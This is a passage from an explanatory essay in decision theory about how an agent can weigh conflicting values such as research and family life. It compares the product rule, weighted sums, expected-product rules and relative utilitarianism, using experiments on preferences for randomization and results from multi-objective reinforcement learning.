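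It is less clear that multiplication explains the result. Participants also preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one with the best outcome for the worst-off group, and to the one with the largest sum after a penalty for inequality. But for some penalty sizes, the penalized sum and the product always gave the same choice, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. The product also depends on where zero is set. If every saving in the example were $100 higher, the unequal proposal would have the larger product, about 4.1 million against 3.4 million. Asking for the best "compromise" may also have steered participants away from a proposal that gives one group almost nothing.

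For someone choosing between two jobs, the more serious limitation is that the experiment had no lotteries. Each proposal had a definite result for every group, so the answers don't show whether people would average over chance before multiplying or multiply within each outcome first. Only averaging first makes a coin flip better than both options. Moore and colleagues suggest that their method could also study conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal welfare, but they tested only conflicts between groups. Their results are good evidence that many people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, and they support the product rule as one formula for that dislike.

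### People who pay for a coin flip

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a series of choices between two lotteries for money. In one of the harder choices, the first lottery paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal probability, and the second paid between $1.60 and $2.80. For each pair, students could at one point also pay five cents to have a computer toss a coin between the two lotteries.

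An expected-utility maximizer would never pay for the coin, but 29% of the students did so at least once. They did it mainly when neither lottery was clearly better: 24% paid in one of the hard choices, compared with 8% in the easy ones and 4% where one lottery was at least as good whatever happened. The fee was very small, since only one of 61 rounds counted for payment and the students didn't know which. Even so, paying it rules out the explanation that they were merely indifferent.

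The students also faced some choices three times in a row, after a warning that the question would repeat. Seventy-one percent gave different answers to the same question at least once. Most of those who explained why said they did it on purpose, and about 70% of that group mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. One student wanted "to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". That is a mistake when only one round counts, because mixing two lotteries never gives a higher chance of winning at least a given amount than choosing the lottery that is better for that amount. So some of these students may have carried over a habit that makes sense for investments, where a person owns some of each.

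Agranov and Ortoleva explain the behaviour with a model that closely resembles bargaining within one person. The agent has several utility functions for money. For each one, it finds the certain payment that is as good as the lottery, and it values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. If one lottery scores badly on the first utility function and another scores badly on the second, a mixture may be tolerable on both. The model gives priority to the utility function with the lowest valuation without needing zero points, because it can express every valuation in dollars, whereas research and family life have no common unit of this kind.

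Agranov and Ortoleva's (2022) overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, reports that how often people randomize depends heavily on the set-up. In one study, 53% of participants used a coin when it was free. In another, participants chose an option labelled "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, although it also led to a random draw. About a third randomized between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and someone else, but only 6% did so between money and a mug for themselves. The 6% figure makes it harder to extend the case for a fair lottery between people to a lottery between one person's own goods.

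When participants could set their own odds of getting either a certain payment or an even chance of $20 or nothing, on average they wanted a mixture for every certain payment from $5.30 to $12, so people who randomize aren't just breaking ties. The product rule also recommends mixing over a range of cases, which is some evidence in its favour. But the overview mentions another explanation, that people let chance decide because they can't compare the two options. An agent that follows the product rule doesn't have this difficulty, since it can compare any two lotteries by their scores.

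Findings like these are evidence against the claim that nobody really wants a coin flip more than both options, but they don't show that wanting it is reasonable. The students who varied their answers were also somewhat more likely to violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people break the independence axiom. Defenders of the axiom consider both patterns mistakes, and its critics can take both as signs of a coherent preference, so the correlation doesn't help decide which side is right.

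People may also benefit from tossing a coin without preferring the toss to either option, as an agent using the product rule might. Zhang and Zhong describe a large field experiment in which people tossed a coin to decide whether to make a change in their lives. Those whose toss came up in favor of change were much more likely to make one, and they reported being happier six months later. If people are usually too cautious about change, a coin can help by getting them to act. Someone hesitating between two job offers could toss a coin for that reason while still believing that one of the jobs is better than the toss.

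Agranov and Ortoleva also mention early results in which the people who liked randomizing over gains disliked it over losses. If those results hold up, the product rule describes even these people poorly. Under that rule, the size of the losses can matter, but a mixture of two tied options never ranks below them as long as every component stays above its zero point.

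## Can weaker values be protected without ever preferring a coin flip?

An agent that wants to leave something for every component doesn't have to use the product rule. Suppose the person with the two jobs gets another offer, job C, which is worth 0.45 to research and 0.45 to family life. With equal weights and both zero points at 0, three rules score the possibilities as follows:

| | Job A (1, 0) | Job B (0, 1) | Job C (0.45, 0.45) | Fair coin between A and B |
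|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Product rule | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| Expected-product rule | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |

The weighted-sum rule ranks A, B and the coin equally, while the product rule ranks the coin first. The expected-product rule, the reversed procedure from earlier (multiply within each outcome, then average), ranks job C first.

### Multiplying within each outcome

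As with the earlier job worth (0.4, 0.4), this rule satisfies independence, because it averages one fixed score per outcome, but breaks unanimity. The coin gives research and family life an expected utility of 0.5 each, and job C gives them only 0.45 each, yet the rule doesn't prefer the coin. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum satisfies both unanimity and the four axioms.

The violation can be large. With the zero points at 0, the agent would still take job C if it were worth only 0.01 to each component, although both components would expect fifty times as much from the coin. The product rule has the opposite problem, since an agent that follows it will risk almost everything to get a coin flip, as in Peitler's case of the device that may destroy the item. Lowering the zero points makes both problems less extreme. If both zero points are lowered by c, job A and the coin each score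 c(1 + c) under the expected-product rule, and job C scores (0.45 + c)². Job C then wins only if c is below 2.025.

The exact formula also matters more here. Taking a root doesn't change the product rule's ranking, but it can change this rule's, because the agent takes the root before averaging. For example, both components are indifferent between a certain (0.5, 0.5) and an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0). The plain product gives the certain outcome 0.25 and the gamble 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble even though neither component does. The geometric mean is the better version because it gives both options 0.5.

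Either version protects weaker components only loosely. If the options are worth (1, 0.1) and (0.05, 1), their products are 0.1 and 0.05, so the agent takes the first option, which gives the second component a tenth of its maximum. Under the product rule, each component's expected utility would be at least half of its maximum.

Whether it is reasonable to override both components depends on what their utilities measure. If the values are useless without each other, like the two pieces of the puzzle, a component's expected utility is not the goal, and multiplying within outcomes is correct. If research and family life are each worth having alone, overriding them is harder to defend, because research's utility scale already includes its attitude to risk, and on that scale a half chance of job A is better than job C. A defender can reply that the person will live through only one outcome, and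 that either result of the coin flip leaves one value with nothing.

### One choice or many

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains software agents to pursue several goals at once, draws the same distinction. An agent's "return" is its total reward on each goal over one run, and "scalarizing" means turning those totals into a single number. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard criteria. "Scalarized expected returns" means averaging each goal's total over many runs and then scalarizing, as the product rule does. "Expected scalarized returns" means scalarizing each run's totals and then averaging, as the expected-product rule does. The two criteria agree whenever the scalarizing function is a weighted sum.

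Mertens and colleagues recommend the first criterion for a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average speed and power use. They recommend the second for a patient who will have a treatment only once and so gets no benefit from a good average. A person choosing a career is much more like the patient.

The two criteria nearly agree when a choice is repeated many times. If a fair coin decides whether research or family life gets each of 100 weekends, the expected total for each is 50, and the product of those expectations is 2,500. Multiplying the actual totals and then averaging gives 2,475, only 1% less, because the totals will probably be close to even. For a single weekend, the figures are 0.25 and 0. Because the product rule ignores actual results, it can do a lot of harm in one large choice but does little over many small ones.

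*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the three jobs, in which an agent can get (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). Maximizing a weighted sum leads to one of the extremes. Maximizing the product of the expected returns leads to a fair coin flip between the extremes, which scores 5 × 5 = 25. Maximizing the expected product leads to (4, 4), which scores 16.

They then suppose that the agent has already collected (2, 0). The possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so an agent that follows the expected-product rule switches to the option that favours the second component. It has to remember what each component has received but, unlike an updateless agent that follows the product rule, it doesn't have to remember chances that came to nothing. It also never wants to pay for another flip.

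No adjustment can make this second criterion reward an even spread of chances. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers results that each give everything to one objective and nothing to the rest. If all these results have the same score, the average score is the same however the agent divides probability among them. Kim and colleagues propose a broader formula that transforms each run's totals, averages the transformed totals across runs and then applies another function to those averages. If that last function rewards balance, the agent can again prefer a coin flip.

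### Ruling out any benefit from randomizing

Peitler starts by forbidding the strict preference for a coin flip and asks which bargaining rules remain. The proposal combines two axioms about lotteries. Nash's solution violates the first, "no benefit of randomization". The second, convexity, requires that if lotteries are available and two options are both best, every mixture of them is also best.

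The remaining four conditions are more familiar. An option isn't best if another available option is better for one party and at least as good for the others. Changing the unit of a utility scale doesn't change which options are best. If the situation is symmetrical between the parties, so is the set of best options. Removing options that aren't best doesn't affect which options are best, provided that each party's highest available utility stays the same.

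Peitler's symmetry condition is weaker than Nash's, which requires equal utilities in a symmetrical situation. Without lotteries, Nash's condition can give an absurd result. If the only options are (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (0, 0), it selects (0, 0). Peitler's condition lets the first two tie.

Exactly one rule satisfies all six conditions. It is called relative utilitarianism, and it maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{m_i}$$

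where $x_i$ is party i's utility measured from the zero point and $m_i$ is the highest utility that any available option gives that party. Each party's scale therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the rule adds up the results. The proof for two parties has four steps:

1. Take the options (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, k) and (k, 1), for some k between 0 and 1. Only the last two can be best, since they are at least as good for both parties as the others. By symmetry, both are best.
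2. Allow lotteries. The two options are still best because randomizing brings no benefit, and by convexity every mixture of them is best too. These mixtures are the points whose utilities add up to 1 + k.
3. Take any other set of options in which each party's maximum is 1, and choose k so that the largest available total is 1 + k. The set fits inside the one from step 2 and has the same maximums. Removing the extra points therefore changes nothing, and the best options are those with the largest total.
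4. If the maximums aren't 1, rescale each party's utilities until they are. Changing units makes no difference, so the same rule applies.

Peitler points out that the two axioms about lotteries are much weaker than the full von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the result doesn't just repeat Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler's theorem covers parties with equal weights, and extending it to unequal weights requires adding a continuity condition and a form of the independence axiom.

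Relative utilitarianism stops a component from winning merely because its numbers are large. In an example from *Funding Public Projects* (2020), two people each contribute one unit of money to a common fund. A unit spent on project *a* is worth 1 to each of them, while a unit spent on project *b* is worth 0 to the first person and 3 to the second. Adding up the raw utilities sends all the money to *b*, so the first person gets nothing for their contribution. Relative utilitarianism divides each person's utility by the most they could get, which is 2 for the first person and 6 for the second. A unit spent on *a* is then worth 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and a unit spent on *b* is worth 1/2, so all the money goes to *a*. The product rule puts 1.5 units into *a* and 0.5 into *b*.

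But relative utilitarianism doesn't guarantee anyone a share. Peitler notes that if two people who value money linearly divide a dollar, every complete division is equally good, including giving all of it to one person. Relative utilitarianism also ranks the jobs the same way as the equally weighted sum, with A and B tied at 1 and C behind at 0.9.

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) states that when each of n people simply likes or dislikes each outcome, a fair rule should give everyone an outcome they like at least 1/n of the time. If two people like one outcome and a third likes only another, maximizing the sum of utilities always picks the first outcome. The product rule picks the third person's outcome one third of the time. Everyone's utilities here run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism makes the same choice as the sum and fails to meet this minimum.

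### Options that nobody takes

Rescaling to the available options has another cost. Suppose the options are P, worth (1, 0.4), Q, worth (0.5, 1), and R, worth (0, 2), with the zero points fixed at 0. The maximums are 1 and 2, which gives these scores:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three available | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| R removed | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | not available |

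The agent chooses Q when R is unavailable but P when R is available, even though it doesn't choose R. Including R doubles the second component's maximum, which halves the value of each unit that component gains. A component can therefore lose influence because of an option that it ranks highly but the agent would not choose.

The product rule doesn't do this if its zero points stay fixed. Among sure options, it picks Q whether or not R is available. If lotteries are available, removing R changes its choice, but only because the best lottery gave R a 37.5% chance.

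*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) defends letting the list of options affect the ranking. It uses Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. The example is less convincing for P and Q. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so the guest is choosing between different acts. Removing R doesn't seem to change what P or Q would be like.

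They give a better example in favour of looking beyond the available options. Four kindergarten children prefer an outcome that gives each of them 1,001 toys to one that gives each of them 1,000, but in the first outcome a fifth child dies of a curable illness. If we consider only who prefers which of these two outcomes, the count is four against one. We can see how little the extra toy matters to each of the four by comparing it with outcomes in which that child would die instead, even though none of those outcomes can happen.

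This suggests scaling each component's utilities to all possible outcomes, not just the options now available. If R stays in that larger set, removing it from the menu no longer changes the choice between P and Q. But someone has to decide which outcomes belong in the set, and including a component's extravagant dream would make its ordinary gains count for less in every choice. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) bases its scale only on undominated options, meaning those where no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. That excludes many irrelevant options, but not R, because R is the second component's favourite.

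Peitler and Schlag also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a rule uses only individuals' preferences, treats individuals alike, and satisfies the four axioms and the stricter Pareto condition. Then it can't both ignore preferences about unavailable options and stay unaffected when available options are removed. The impossibility doesn't apply to a weighted sum with fixed units, because that sum uses comparisons of units that preferences don't supply.

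Peitler and Schlag apply the version scaled to the menu to a single person, treating each period of life as a separate self. If each self looks forward to later consumption and doesn't care about the past, the rule recommends consumption that rises over time. They leave open whether that assumption about the past is plausible. If each additional unit of consumption were worth as much as the one before, the rule would recommend saving everything for the last period. The other periods get a share only if each additional unit is worth less.

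### Dividing time or money

Diminishing returns can protect a weaker value even under a weighted sum. Suppose a person can divide their working life between research and family in any proportion, and each value's utility is the square root of its share of the time. An even split gives each value a utility of about 0.71, while a coin flip that awards all the time to one of them gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The split is better for both values, so any rule that respects unanimity ranks it above the coin flip. With equal weights, the even split is the best option under the product, weighted-sum and expected-product rules.

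More generally, if for every lottery some sure option is at least as good for every component, the product rule never prefers a lottery to all the sure options. It still violates the independence axiom in other comparisons.

The weaker value's share shrinks much faster under the weighted sum than under the product rule:

| Weight on family life | Share of time under the weighted sum | Share of time under the product rule |
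|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | about 15.5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | about 1.2% | 10% |

Even these small shares depend on the square root making the first few hours extremely valuable. If a share t of the time instead gave each value a utility of ln(1 + t), maximizing the weighted sum would leave family life no time once its weight fell to a third or less.

Diminishing returns don't help when the choice is indivisible, as with the original two jobs. They are also absent when every dollar a donor gives does equal good, or when a goal has a threshold, such as having to finish medical training to become a doctor.

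An agent can't create this protection by declaring that returns diminish, because each component's utility function comes from that component's own preferences over lotteries. If the research component is indifferent between half the time for certain and an even chance of all or none of it, its utility is proportional to time. The agent could still take the square root of each component's utility within every outcome, add the roots and average over chance. That rule satisfies independence and chooses job C, which scores about 1.34 against 1 for the coin flip. But it breaks unanimity, as the expected-product rule does, and requires the agent to compare utility units across components.

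### Paying the component that loses

People who disagree about an indivisible item can often settle the dispute with money. Peitler mentions an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. If they toss a coin for it, their expected gains are $50 and $25. If the first person takes the item and pays the second $50, both gain $50 for certain, which is better than the coin toss for the second person and no worse for the first.

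*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives the general condition, which is that both parties value the currency linearly and each has enough to pay for any move between the possible outcomes. The best available pairs of utilities then lie on a straight line, and Nash's solution is to create the largest total gain and divide it equally. A reader objected that an equal division isn't obviously fair when one party's abilities produce most of the gain, but this objection is about the size of the payment, which a coin flip wouldn't settle.

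Within one person, trade-offs across choices can take the place of money, as they did for Jenny. Suppose the person choosing between the two jobs also has free time to divide between research and family life, worth 0.6 in total to whichever value gets it. They could take the research job and give all the free time to family, for utilities of (1, 0.6), or take the family job and give it all to research, for (0.6, 1). Under the product rule, either plan scores 0.6 and a fair coin between them scores 0.64, so the free time reduces the coin's advantage but doesn't remove it. If the free time were worth 1 or more, the person could give both values equal utility whichever job they took, and the coin would have no advantage.

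So side payments fail for the largest choices, where nothing else in the person's life is valuable enough to make up for the loss. They also require the person to keep the bargain. Someone who takes the research job after agreeing to keep their evenings for their family must still do so years later, when it may seem necessary to spend the evenings on research too.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that side payments could instead be made in the weights themselves. It describes Andrew Critch's model of an AI system that acts for several people with different beliefs. The system maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities and gives more weight to whoever predicts events better, so each person in effect bets influence on their own beliefs. The weights on two moral theories could shift in the same way if the theories disagreed about facts, such as whether fish feel pain. This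 method can't shift weight between research and family life, because neither makes predictions.

Compensation protects the loser only if someone pays it, and Peitler and Schlag show how adding up money can hide this. In their example, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or $30 to everyone if the law forbids different prices. The single price raises the total benefit to consumers from $71,250 to $82,500, but the students' part falls from $10,000 to $2,500. Adults could compensate the students and still gain, but usually they don't. With equal numbers in each group, the rule scaled to all possible prices favours separate prices, because the students lose a larger fraction of their possible benefit than the adults gain. A person who neglects one value because they could make up for it later makes the same mistake if they never do.

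### How the rules compare

The table assumes that zero points stay fixed. Without that assumption, removing an option can change the choice under every rule here except the weighted sum with fixed units.

| Rule | Satisfies independence | Satisfies unanimity | Avoids comparing units | Stable when unchosen options are removed | Share for weaker values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed units | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None guaranteed |
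| Relative utilitarianism, scaled to the available options | Yes, for a given list of options | Yes | Yes | No | None guaranteed |
| Relative utilitarianism, scaled to all possible options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the longer list doesn't change | None guaranteed |
| Product rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In expectation, at least the component's weight times its maximum |
| Expected-product rule | Yes | Only between certain outcomes | Yes | Yes | Something in every outcome, if any option gives every component something |
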